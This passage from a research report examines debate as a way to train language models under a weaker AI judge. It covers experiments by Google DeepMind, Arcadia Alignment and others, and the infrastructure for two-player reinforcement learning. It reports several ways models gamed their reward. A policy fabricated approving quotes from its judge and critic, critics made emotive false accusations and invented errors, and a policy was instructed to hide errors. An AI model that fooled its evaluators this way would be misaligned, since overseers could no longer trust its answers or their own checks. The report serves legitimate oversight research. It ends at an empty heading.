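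Arnesen and colleagues adapted direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model pairs of responses and makes it more likely to write the better one, instead of using standard reinforcement learning. At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches for the same side, and the debate continued from both. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. Standard DPO uses only which speech did better, but Arnesen and colleagues also used the margin. They trained the model to prefer the first speech with probability σ(γ(r₀ − r₁)), where r₀ and r₁ are the rewards for the first and second speeches, γ is 7 for debate, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Rewards of 0.7 and 0.5 give a target of about 80%, while rewards of 0.7 and 0.1 give about 99%, so the model learns more from a clear difference than from a narrow one.

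After training on about 15,000 pairs, the debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive, but the judge got no better at telling when they were right.

Little of debate's advantage seems to have come from rebuttal. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 68% with a single consultant. When it read arguments from two consultants side by side, each defending a different answer without seeing the other's case, it was right 75% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving the judge a case for each answer, which a developer could do without a debate.

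There was also some evidence that an opponent discourages judge hacking. Debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story after training as before. The versions that did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, so they had probably learned tricks that worked specifically on the training judge. However, the experiment trained a small model only lightly, and because the answers were assigned, Arnesen and colleagues could not measure whether the model's own answers improved.

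### A critic that learned to attack everything

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with one by Wells and colleagues (2026), who let the proposer choose its answer and measured how often that answer was right. Wells's team trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, on the harder problems in a collection of competition mathematics. The judge was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that stayed fixed during training. In the short format, the judge read a proposal and one critique. In the long format, the proposer then replied and the critic made a closing statement.

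Wells and colleagues expected consultancy to do worst, since a lone proposer could exploit such a weak judge, and RLVR to do best, since it used the reference answers. Proposer accuracy rose under every method, and both debate formats ended up between consultancy and RLVR. When a copy of Qwen3-30B was the judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart, which makes sense because that judge could classify answers almost perfectly before training.

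The critic, however, learned to condemn every proposal in harsh and emotive language, for instance by repeating that a correct solution fell short of a complete proof. In the long format, it learned to agree with the proposal at first and attack it in the closing statement, when the proposer could no longer respond. After about 50 training steps, the Llama judge's verdicts were much less accurate, mainly because the critic had persuaded it to reject correct answers. The stronger judge's accuracy also fell, but more slowly and by less.

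The accuracy gain is less certain than the judge hacking. The published curves come from a single random seed, although Wells and colleagues saw similar patterns in other runs. They also put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model had already nearly mastered these problems, and that Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to work within that limit. That would not explain debate's lead over consultancy, since the proposer faced the same problems in both, but more runs are needed to show that this lead was not luck.

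### Why the proposer can improve under an unfair judge

The proposer can improve while the judge's accuracy falls, as long as right answers still earn more than wrong ones. The size of that difference affects how fast the proposer learns. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The critic then becomes so forceful that the judge accepts only 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, while the proposer goes from 60% right to 80% right. The judge's accuracy has fallen from 82% to 42%, and the gap between the two acceptance rates has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 20, but right answers still earn more.

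| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposer accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Judge accepts right answers | 90% | 30% |
| Judge accepts wrong answers | 30% | 10% |
| Judge accuracy | 82% | 42% |
| Extra reward for being right | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Critic's average reward | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The judge is now correct less than half the time, but a right answer still receives three times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Training should therefore still favor right answers, even though the proposer will usually lose.

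Learning gets slower because the extra reward for being right has shrunk to a third of what it was, while the verdicts are just as random as before. (The two variances, 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, add up to 0.30 before and after.) Detecting this extra reward as reliably as before would take nine times as many debates. If the critic won every debate, right and wrong answers would both earn nothing and the proposer would stop learning.

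The outcome would be worse if false objections worked better against right answers than against wrong ones. For example, a careful solution with many steps might give a critic more to object to than a short wrong one. If the judge then accepted 10% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, the same training would make the proposer worse. A developer without reference answers would have trouble telling the two situations apart, because the proposer's reward is low in both.

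Wells and colleagues suggest that a dishonest critic might be acceptable if users only see the proposer's answer. In self-play, however, the same model plays both roles, so the developer would release a model that had spent half its training learning to make false accusations persuasively. Nobody is publicly known to have measured how far this behavior carries over to the model's other work.

### Whether the critic needs training at all

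In 2026, Dewi Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N sampling to study the proposer and critic separately. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, scored each exchange from 0 to 1.

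Once all the exchanges were scored, the researchers could calculate which solution would win under different amounts of critic optimization. More optimization means giving more weight to the most damaging critiques, as training would. Suppose solution A scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 against three critiques, and solution B scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. A wins on average, 0.63 to 0.57, but B wins against the most damaging critique, 0.5 to 0.2. If damaging critiques are usually sound, the winning solution should be right more often as they get more weight.

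The main experiment had 28 questions on competitive programming, formal proofs in Lean, and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of the puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used. The researchers mostly chose questions that Sonnet got right less than 60% of the time.

- **The judge alone.** On programming, choosing solutions by the judge's score made them less accurate, so selection among 20 answers was enough to produce overoptimization. On the puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 points.
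- **Adding a critic.** An ordinary critique, with no selection, reduced the judge hacking on programming and Lean.
- **Adding a rebuttal.** This raised accuracy on programming and the puzzles but lowered it on Lean.
- **Optimizing the critic.** Selecting for the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to overall accuracy in any of the three areas.

Giving the proposer extra thinking time helped less than debate did on programming and the puzzles, but more than debate did on Lean. In a follow-up, one of the researchers found that much of the benefit of sampling many critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over them. Picking out the strongest critique added very little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit in this experiment by prompting an existing model for several critiques and averaging the judge's scores,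 without training a second player.

One programming question, about a random walk on a star-shaped network, shows how a stronger critic can help. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. A weak critic tried several small cases, which all seemed to fit the formula, but insisted without proof that it was wrong. The judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critic tried a center point with two neighbors and said that the walk takes 4 steps on average to visit both, while the formula gives 6. The judge's estimate then fell to zero.

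The correct value is 5. The walk takes one step to the first neighbor, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other neighbor. The critique was right that the formula was wrong, but the number it offered as proof was also wrong, and the judge did not notice. Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample, and it did convince the judge. A critic trained on such verdicts would learn that giving a definite number wins, even if the number is wrong.

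The finding that the critic needs no training is weaker than it looks. The estimates become noisier as selection increases, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit, and some individual questions showed a clear effect. The debaters could not reason privately, so critics often listed several false flaws before finding a real one, which probably made the judge distrust them. Best-of-N also optimizes for one question at a time, so unlike training, it cannot find a trick that works on every question. The researchers consider success in this kind of test necessary but not sufficient for success in reinforcement learning.

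Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from preliminary training runs with a fixed critic model. Those runs did no better than training with the judge alone, or did worse, and the researchers concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The two findings are compatible if a fixed critic is good enough at first but the proposer eventually learns to evade its criticism. Nobody has tested this directly by training the same models on the same tasks with each kind of critic.

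### Frozen and retrained judges in an image game

Another way to limit judge hacking is to keep correcting the judge. In 2026, researchers rebuilt the 2018 pixel game to test whether debate still has an advantage when the judge adapts. The judge, a small neural network, saw 4 of the 36 squares in an image. In consultancy, one agent named what the image showed and chose all four squares. In debate, an opponent chose two of them. The researchers used a search program in place of trained agents. It looked for the moves that the current judge would score best, and the researchers could make the search weaker or stronger. They used six datasets, two versions each of three image collections.

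One set of experiments, which involved no language, used a frozen judge that had learned from randomly chosen squares. As the consultant's search got stronger, overoptimization reduced accuracy on all six datasets, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. Under debate, accuracy with the strongest search ranged from 4.0 points lower to 1.8 points higher than with no search. The opponent stopped the first agent from finding the rare combinations of squares that fooled the judge.

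However, the agent's answer without search was in effect the judge's average opinion over random selections of squares, and debate never beat this by more than 2.9 points. A developer could have matched most of debate's performance by averaging the weak judge's opinions, without using agents.

In the other experiments, the judge kept learning from the squares that the agents chose, with the true label as its target, and debate lost its advantage. When the judge could see which answer the agent had given, the consultant was right on 94.4% of handwritten digits, and the best version of debate was right on 94.1%. The judge had learned mostly to trust the agent's answer, but to penalize it when the visible squares showed it was false.

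These results suggest that debate mainly helps by protecting a judge that nobody can correct. Images are a poor test of whether it also helps by breaking a hard question into easier ones or explaining reasoning the judge would have missed, because the agents could only reveal squares. Retraining the judge also required true labels, as it did in Anthropic's experiment.

### Changing what the critic is paid for

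Wells and colleagues blame the false criticism on two features of their game. The critic gained from a rejection even when the answer was right, and it spoke last in both formats. Researchers have suggested several changes to the rules but have tested few of them in training.

Telling the critic to be honest does not seem to be enough to keep it honest. Kenton and colleagues prompted some critics to confirm correct solutions and raise only important flaws, and others to make the strongest case against the solution. Both kinds received a reward of 1 − r, and both ended up attacking and nitpicking in the same way.

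If the proposer and critic write their closing statements at the same time, neither can save an attack for when the other can no longer reply. This would prevent the trick of agreeing first and denouncing later, but it would not stop the critic from making false objections earlier in the debate.

**Penalties for false criticism.** A critic could lose reward when the proposer shows that an objection is false. Suppose a critic earns 1 if the judge rejects the answer and nothing for conceding. If a false objection to a right answer wins 70% of the time and the judge recognizes it as false 20% of the time, the penalty must exceed 3.5 to make conceding the better choice, because 0.7 − 0.2 × 3.5 = 0. With a penalty of 4, a sound objection to a wrong answer still earns 0.7 on average if it wins 90% of the time and the judge mistakenly calls it false 5% of the time, so an honest critic still has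 a reason to object. If the judge makes that mistake 20% of the time, the average falls to 0.1, and the critic has little reason to criticize anything. The penalty therefore depends on the judge's ability to recognize false objections, which Wells and colleagues' judge lacked. It would also give the proposer a reason to call every objection false.

A developer who has reference answers can reward the critic for moving the judge toward the correct verdict, whichever side that favors. Kenton and colleagues tried this with fixed solutions, and the critic improved only slowly. The same model quickly learned to classify the solutions itself, but it had trouble convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

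Anthropic's 2023 plan let a debate end without a winner if neither side made a complete case, so that the judge would not have to guess when an argument was confusing. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in some preliminary runs, but those runs did no better than training with the judge alone.

**Assigned sides.** Giving each debater an answer to defend guarantees a disagreement and puts both cases before the judge. But it also rewards the model for defending falsehoods, and it can't train the model to propose correct answers, because the answers are assigned. When Wells and colleagues let two debaters each propose a solution, the two often proposed the same one and then agreed or argued about trivial details. The image game had a similar problem when each side's reward was the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for its opponent's. If both sides named the same digit, the reward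 was always zero, regardless of which squares the judge saw. A judge that saw only the squares was right about 58% of the time, slightly worse than with random squares. Accuracy rose to as much as 88% when the opponent had to wait until all the squares were visible before naming its digit.

The proposer-and-critic format avoids the problem of identical answers by giving the critic no answer of its own. But the critic then has nothing to defend, so it can attack without risk. Google DeepMind kept this format for its much larger training run and used a word limit to restrain the critic.

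## Google DeepMind's debate training experiment of August 2026

In August 2026, a Google DeepMind group published the debate experiment that comes closest to how developers train released models. The group trained a capable model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. At its best, the debate-trained policy was about two percentage points more accurate than one trained by ordinary RLAIF. Its accuracy stayed near that level as training continued, while the RLAIF policy learned to fool the judge and became less accurate.

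### Models, questions and judge

Kenton and colleagues started every run from the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, which had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. The questions came from a private collection that resembles the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The researchers trained the policy on half of the questions and measured its validation accuracy on the other half.

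The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller public model that answered 66.7% of the validation questions correctly on its own. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the run the judge was grading a model that was better at math. Kenton and colleagues chose this arrangement because they expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next. But the judge and the policy have similar architectures and training data, whereas a person supervising a superhuman system would have much less in common with it.

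The judge's instructions were to ignore persuasive language, to expect objections even to correct solutions, and to reject any solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it. The critic could reason privately at any length, but it lost reward in proportion to how far its critique exceeded a word limit.

### Two points at the peak

| Training method | What determines the reward | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
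| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLAIF | Judge reads the solution | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Debate | Judge reads the solution and one critique | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| RLVR | Program compares the final answer with the reference answer | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

RLVR is an approximate ceiling because it rewards exactly what the experiment measures. RLVR scored 77.30, debate 74.74, and RLAIF 72.63. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR (2.11 of 4.67 points).

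The percentage of the gap that debate recovered depends heavily on a single RLVR run. It would be about 66% if RLVR's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, and about a third if the peak were the same distance above the estimate.

Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they call this estimate overconfident. Their calculation treats every answer as independent evidence, although the policy answered some questions several times and most of its answers to a hard question tend to be wrong. If four answers to one question provided only as much evidence as one, the standard errors would double and the probability would fall to about 93%.

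The calculation also pools all the runs of each method. The three RLAIF runs differed only in their random seeds. Of the four debate runs, three had different word limits (50, 100 and 150 words) and the fourth had a different critic prompt. Kenton and colleagues checked that the debate runs behaved alike, but three or four runs per method give only a rough idea of how much results vary by chance.

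The way the researchers located the peaks may also favor debate slightly. They used the same validation answers both to find each run's best point and to measure accuracy there. The highest point of a noisy curve usually overstates the true peak, and a curve that stays near its top for longer has more chances to produce a reading that is high by chance.

The best estimate of the gain is still about two points. That would be a modest benefit from adding a second player to a training run if the developer could always stop RLAIF at its peak.

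### Knowing when to stop

In the RLAIF runs, the judge's reward kept rising after accuracy began to fall, so a developer without reference answers could not have told when accuracy peaked. This is why Kenton and colleagues consider debate's stability more important than its higher peak accuracy.

They measured the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let a be the number of right answers the judge accepts, b the wrong answers it accepts, c the right answers it rejects and d the wrong answers it rejects. The coefficient is

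(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)).

A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. For example, a judge that accepts 70 of 75 right answers and 5 of 25 wrong ones has an accuracy of 90% and a coefficient of 0.73. If the policy then learns to make the judge accept all 75 right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, accuracy falls only to 80%, but the coefficient falls to 0.40.

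Under RLAIF the coefficient fell steadily. In one late example, a boss puts nine numbered letters, in order, on top of a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary always types the top letter, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer's solution allowed any of letters 1 to 7 to be left and always put letter 9 next, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. With k older letters left, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, so the correct total is Σ C(7, k)(k + 2) = 704.

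The solution then included made-up approving reactions from the judge and from the critic, called Bob in the experiment. It said that "Bob can't find flaws" and that this was an easy win. The judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted the answer. Such impersonation appeared about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by the time it was 60% complete. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

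The prompt may have influenced the form of this trick. It included a warning to the proposer that an opponent named Bob would examine the solution, even in RLAIF runs, which had no opponent. A developer's ordinary RLAIF prompt wouldn't mention an opponent, so the policy might learn different tricks. It would probably still learn some, since Kenton and colleagues report that a single policy learned to hack the judge in every setup they tried.

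With a critic present, the judge's quality held up for much longer and the proposer did not develop these tricks. In one debate, the proposer had to find the minimum of an expression in three variables and answered about 15.86. The critic objected, in under 100 words, that no positive real numbers could produce that value. The judge confirmed the objection, which helped it reject the answer even though it had tried at length and failed to find the true minimum (about 15.97).

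Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the players were still improving late in training. They played each version of the proposer against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in the run, and did the same for the critic. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer for the first 40%, about when accuracy levelled off. After that, neither clearly improved, and the two did not cycle through strategies that beat each other in turn. The plateau therefore looks like a settled state, though the test can't rule out a much better strategy that neither player had tried. The judge's quality also declined somewhat under debate, so accuracy might still fall in a much longer run.

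Some developers could guard against a decline without debate. If experts checked 1,900 answers at each of several points during a run, the developer could measure the model's accuracy to within about two percentage points and go back to the best version. This would remove much of debate's advantage on questions that experts can check, slowly and at some expense, but it would not help with answers that nobody can check.

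Stopping at the peak would also leave in place any bad behavior the policy had already learned. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that is rewarded for changing the tests it is supposed to pass. If this happens often enough, the agent may learn more generally that the ends justify the means. The researchers think debate would help alignment mainly by preventing such mistaken rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, more than through training on special honesty tasks. The experiment didn't test this directly, because it measured only whether mathematical answers were correct.

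### The word limit

These results depend on keeping the critic's messages short. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every question, and Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. In their view, the critic has the advantage because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

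With the limit, the critic settled on either pointing out steps that the proposer had skipped or quibbling about wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem had to be real. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the eight votes, but even one vote earned the critic 0.125. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

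Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie if this makes the proposer's answers better. They compare it to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. But they were disappointed by how often the critic relied on bold type, capital letters and claims of a catastrophic flaw.

The limit also restricts honest criticism. A critic can point out a wrong step in the solution to a competition problem in 100 words, but might need several pages to explain why an experiment's control group was unsuitable. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit could keep the judge from learning about subtle errors.

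The researchers had the reference answers, so they could also see that the limit worked. For a task without reference answers, a developer could reuse a limit chosen on mathematics, but no one is publicly known to have tested whether a limit that works for mathematics also works for other tasks, such as research reports. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models probably produces judge hacking unless the developer restricts the players. A developer would therefore have to plan for trial and error with each new kind of task.

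### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate helps more when the judge is less able to solve the problems itself. They turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, which left it barely able to solve the problems on its own. The policy trained by RLAIF hacked this judge even faster than the normal one. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's quality, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. With both the critique and the rebuttal, the policy came close to the accuracy it had reached under the normal judge with a critique alone.

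The rebuttal had made no difference in preliminary runs with the normal judge, much as Elasky and colleagues had found with finished models. It may have helped with the weak judge because a proposer has more need to reply once training has taught the critic to make things up. The critic facing the weak judge often did this, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question.

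The rebuttals were also poorly argued, with the proposer writing in capital letters and accusing the critic of misconduct. But the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics with a rebuttal than without one.

These runs also suggest that how fast a judge gets worse may matter more than how good it is at the start. With a rebuttal, the weak judge got worse at about the same rate as the normal judge did with only a critique, and the policies ended up with similar accuracy even though the weak judge started out worse. If this holds more widely, a developer that picks a judge by its accuracy before training could be measuring the less important property.

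### Telling the policy to answer wrongly

Kenton and colleagues also tried training a policy whose instructions conflicted with its reward. They told the proposer to solve each problem privately, then hide a subtle error in its written solution and give a wrong answer. At first it tried to comply, sometimes clumsily. In one solution, it wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer.

Accuracy therefore started much lower than usual, but with the normal judge, both debate and RLAIF raised it to about the same peak as in runs without the instruction. This is probably because a policy can win the judge's votes more easily by solving the problem than by disguising an error. The recovery came from the reward and did not require an opponent. Later in training, debate again held up better than RLAIF.

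In some runs with the weak judge, the critic was also told to argue for the wrong verdict, defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones. It kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often believed it. The proposer still reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in debate without these instructions, which is further evidence that a proposer can learn from an unfair judge.

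Kenton and colleagues describe this as a relatively mild test. The policy had no goal of its own that depended on the instruction, and it stopped following the instruction once ignoring it led to higher reward. A model that had acquired a deceptive goal earlier in training might be more likely to keep it, perhaps by giving correct answers only when it expected the judge to check.

### Simpler remedies that failed

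A developer would prefer a remedy that didn't need a second player, and Kenton and colleagues tried two.

In the first, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem. The one it preferred earned a reward of 1 and the other earned 0. The researchers hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with an incorrect one. Instead, the policy hacked the judge faster than in ordinary RLAIF, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. A comparison also rewards one solution even when both are wrong. The result is relevant to RLHF, which relies on similar comparisons, but it comes from a preliminary run with no separate validation questions.

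The other remedy was to make the proposer write its solution in short, numbered steps, so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary RLAIF and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that following the format took effort away from the mathematics.

A developer could also try to prevent these failures by updating the judge throughout training or limiting how far the policy may drift from its starting point. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to work better than these methods with more capable models, because the critic improves along with the policy. Their experiment shows that debate beats a plain judge, but they reported no comparison with either of the other methods.

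### Persuading the judge of the truth

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in the main runs, probably not because the critic lacked ability. When Kenton and colleagues used reference answers to reward the critic, it learned to classify solutions accurately but improved slowly at persuading the judge of the right verdict.

That is harder than the critic's usual job, because the critic can't rely on a false objection that happens to persuade the judge. Still, the result suggests that the critic had more information than it conveyed. Training the critic for longer may therefore do little unless the judge gets better at using the critic's arguments. This could be one reason why debate did not match RLVR.

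A developer with reference answers for some questions might also conclude that the model trained to classify solutions would be a better judge than Flash Lite, but the policy could still learn to hack that judge.

### Does the critic have to learn?

A fixed critic did not help in the preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, but a prompted critic was enough in Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N study. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

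Reinforcement learning can change the proposer much more than Arcadia Alignment's selection method could, which gives the proposer much more room to learn to evade a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment selected from at most 20 solutions at a time, which can make any type of solution at most 20 times as common. If a model used some trick in one solution out of 10,000, the trick would appear in no more than one in 500 after selection. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and judge impersonation eventually appeared in nearly every RLAIF solution.

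Training can also spread a trick for fooling the judge from one question to others, which best-of-N selection can't do. Kenton and colleagues found signs that judge hacking spreads easily. When they trained on only a fifth of the questions, performance on new questions suffered much more under RLVR than under RLAIF. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. A few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect the policy's answers to many others.

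Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede, so they were adversarial without any training. Google DeepMind's default prompt asked for honesty, and under it the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end. If the fixed critics had a similar prompt, they would have kept conceding, and the judge would have learned little from them. Part of what the critic learned in training may therefore have been a willingness to object, which a different prompt could have produced.

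Arcadia Alignment averaged the judge's scores over 50 critiques of each solution. The reward for a solution normally depends on a single critique during a training run, so a fixed critic of the same quality would give a noisier signal in training.

The training curves would help distinguish these explanations. If the proposer learned to evade a fixed critic, accuracy should have risen and then fallen. If the critic mostly conceded, the run should have looked like RLAIF from the beginning. Kenton and colleagues mention the fixed-critic runs only briefly and do not publish the curves.

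## Fitting a two-player game into reinforcement learning systems

If the critic has to learn alongside the proposer, a developer must train two players at once, but most reinforcement learning software for language models trains only one. This was a serious obstacle before 2025. Researchers and developers have since built several systems that could support debate, and the remaining difficulty is mostly that training is slower and more likely to go wrong.

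### The standard loop

One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works as follows.

1. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt.
2. A grader gives each response a reward R.
3. The algorithm calculates each response's advantage, A = (R − μ)/σ, where μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation.
4. The algorithm makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, within a limit on how much one update can change.

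If four solutions to a math problem earn rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The first two solutions therefore have an advantage of +1, and the other two have an advantage of −1. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) explains that PPO, an older algorithm, uses a second network's prediction of the reward instead of the group average. Engineers call this network a critic, but it outputs only numbers and is unrelated to the critic in a debate.

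The comparison in step 3 is fair because every response answers the same prompt. In debate, the critic's prompt includes the proposer's solution, so it differs from one debate to the next. The two roles also receive different rewards on average, and each player's opponent changes with every update. The judge must read every finished exchange (eight times, in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues), but ordinary RLAIF needs a judge too.

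### Comparing critiques of the same solution

Suppose one critic points out an obvious arithmetic slip and earns 0.75, while another finds a subtle flaw in a different solution and earns 0.5. GRPO would favor the first critique, even though that critic had an easier target. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) describes the same problem in teams of cooperating agents. Once one agent's output becomes another's input, the members of a GRPO group no longer start from the same state, so comparing their rewards makes little sense.

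Kenton and colleagues avoid this with a method they call prefix-then-diverge. For each question, they choose one turn at random, hold the earlier turns (the prefix) fixed, and sample several versions of the chosen turn. They play each version out to a verdict, sampling any later turns once per version. They update the weights only on the chosen turn. When that turn is the critique, all the sampled critiques address the same solution.

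The method generates a lot of text that it doesn't train on. Suppose each debate consists of a solution and one critique, and responses are sampled in groups of eight. Training the proposer takes eight solutions and eight critiques, and training the critic takes one solution and eight critiques. Of these 25 responses, 16 update the weights. RLAIF would need only eight responses to train on eight solutions. With eight votes per debate, the judge also has to give 128 votes, compared with 64 for RLAIF.

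*Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* rejects a similar approach, in which each agent trains separately on fixed inputs, because the extra passes take time and the agents can't adapt to each other. Prefix-then-diverge also needs time for extra passes, but its agents can adapt to each other because the current policy writes new prefixes at every step and both roles train in the same batch.

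Wells and colleagues used a simpler method in the experiment where the critic learned to attack everything. They ran eight complete debates on each question, then compared the proposers with each other and the critics with each other. Every turn contributed to training, but the critics being compared had responded to different solutions. No known public work compares the two methods on the same debate task.

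### A baseline for each role

The average that the algorithm subtracts from each reward is called a baseline. Suppose proposers earn 0.75 on average and critics earn 0.25, so a baseline pooled across both roles is 0.5. In one debate, the proposer wins five of the judge's eight votes, so it earns 0.625 and the critic earns 0.375. This is below average for a proposer and above average for a critic, but subtracting the pooled baseline gives the proposer a positive signal and the critic a negative one.

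| Role | Reward in this debate | Average for the role | Advantage with pooled baseline | Advantage with the role's own baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposer | 0.625 | 0.75 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Critic | 0.375 | 0.25 | −0.125 | +0.125 |

With enough data the errors would cancel, because a better proposal still gets a larger push than a worse one. In a real run the pooled baseline adds noise, and Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, worked out when this noise becomes dangerous for cooperating agents. They found that a pooled baseline multiplies the typical squared size of an agent's updates by roughly

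(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²)/σ²,

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that agent's own rewards, and μ and σ are the pooled values. An agent whose rewards are far from the pooled average gets very large updates, which can destabilize the whole run.

This affects debate less than it affects some teams of agents. When each player has one turn and the rewards are r and 1 − r, the factor is 1 for both. If the proposer also gives a rebuttal, it has two turns to the critic's one, and the pooled average moves toward the proposer's average reward. The critic's factor then rises to about 1.5 if each role's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.25. But even when the factor is 1, half of each squared advantage in this example comes from the difference between the roles, which is unrelated to the quality of the response.

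Feng and colleagues gave each agent its own baseline and standard deviation. Compared with pooled GRPO, this raised average accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on mathematics and 15.2 on search tasks, and it removed most of the sudden jumps in update size.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025), a closer match to debate, trained language models through self-play on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. It kept a running average b of the reward R for each game and role, b ← αb + (1 − α)R, and used R − b as the advantage. Without these separate baselines, the model's reasoning before its moves shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within 100 to 200 training steps, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%. Separate baselines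 are therefore a simple fix for a problem that can ruin a two-player training run.

### Learning against an opponent that keeps changing

A critique that works against the current proposer may fail after the proposer is trained further. Game theorists have algorithms that bring players toward an equilibrium despite this, but most take time that grows with the number of possible moves, and a move in debate can be any text. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proved that the time can stay manageable if each player has a tool that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far, with some random noise added. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a language model slightly toward beating its current opponent, so the proof doesn't cover it.

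Developers have to rely on cautious settings instead. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of its RLAIF value to keep the two players stable. With one critique per debate, only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. Together, these changes would reduce the training on solutions in each step to about an eighth of its RLAIF level, but many training algorithms rescale their updates, so the real slowdown may be smaller. Kenton and colleagues report that debate needed more steps than RLAIF to reach its peak.

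A developer could restore the lost half of the batch by doubling the batch size. The lower learning rate is harder to avoid because it reflects instability, not a shortage of data.

The changing opponent is also part of what makes self-play useful. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its scores on reasoning tests levelled off once it had found ways to exploit that opponent. Under self-play, the model won about half its games against recent versions of itself throughout training and improved more on the tests. However, the rules of these games determined the winner, so neither player could win by misleading a judge.

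### One set of weights or two

Kenton and colleagues warn that when both players share weights, learning one role may interfere with learning the other, but they did not measure how much. Separate weights would prevent this interference. They would also let a developer update one player more often than the other, as recommended in the theory of prover-estimator debate. However, they would double the memory needed for the players.

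Training the two players as separate models takes a lot of memory when the models are large. Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection, takes up about a terabyte in 16-bit form, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A second player of that size would add another terabyte, plus the extra values that training stores for each weight. Feng and colleagues reduce the memory needed by keeping all the models on a shared pool of processors and unloading idle ones. This suits a small experiment in which all the debates are on the same turn at once. In a large run, thousands of debates would be at different stages, so both players would usually be busy and neither could be unloaded.

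A developer could also train a proposer and critic together and pass on only the proposer's behavior to the released model, which might leave behind the critic's habit of false accusation. No developer is publicly known to have tried this with debate, but Reflection transferred behavior between models in a similar way when it trained Beam. The company trained one version on coding, reasoning and other agentic tasks and a second on alignment, then trained a merged model to match the word-by-word probabilities of whichever version was the better teacher for each task. The merged model broadly recovered the performance of both.

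### What a training run costs

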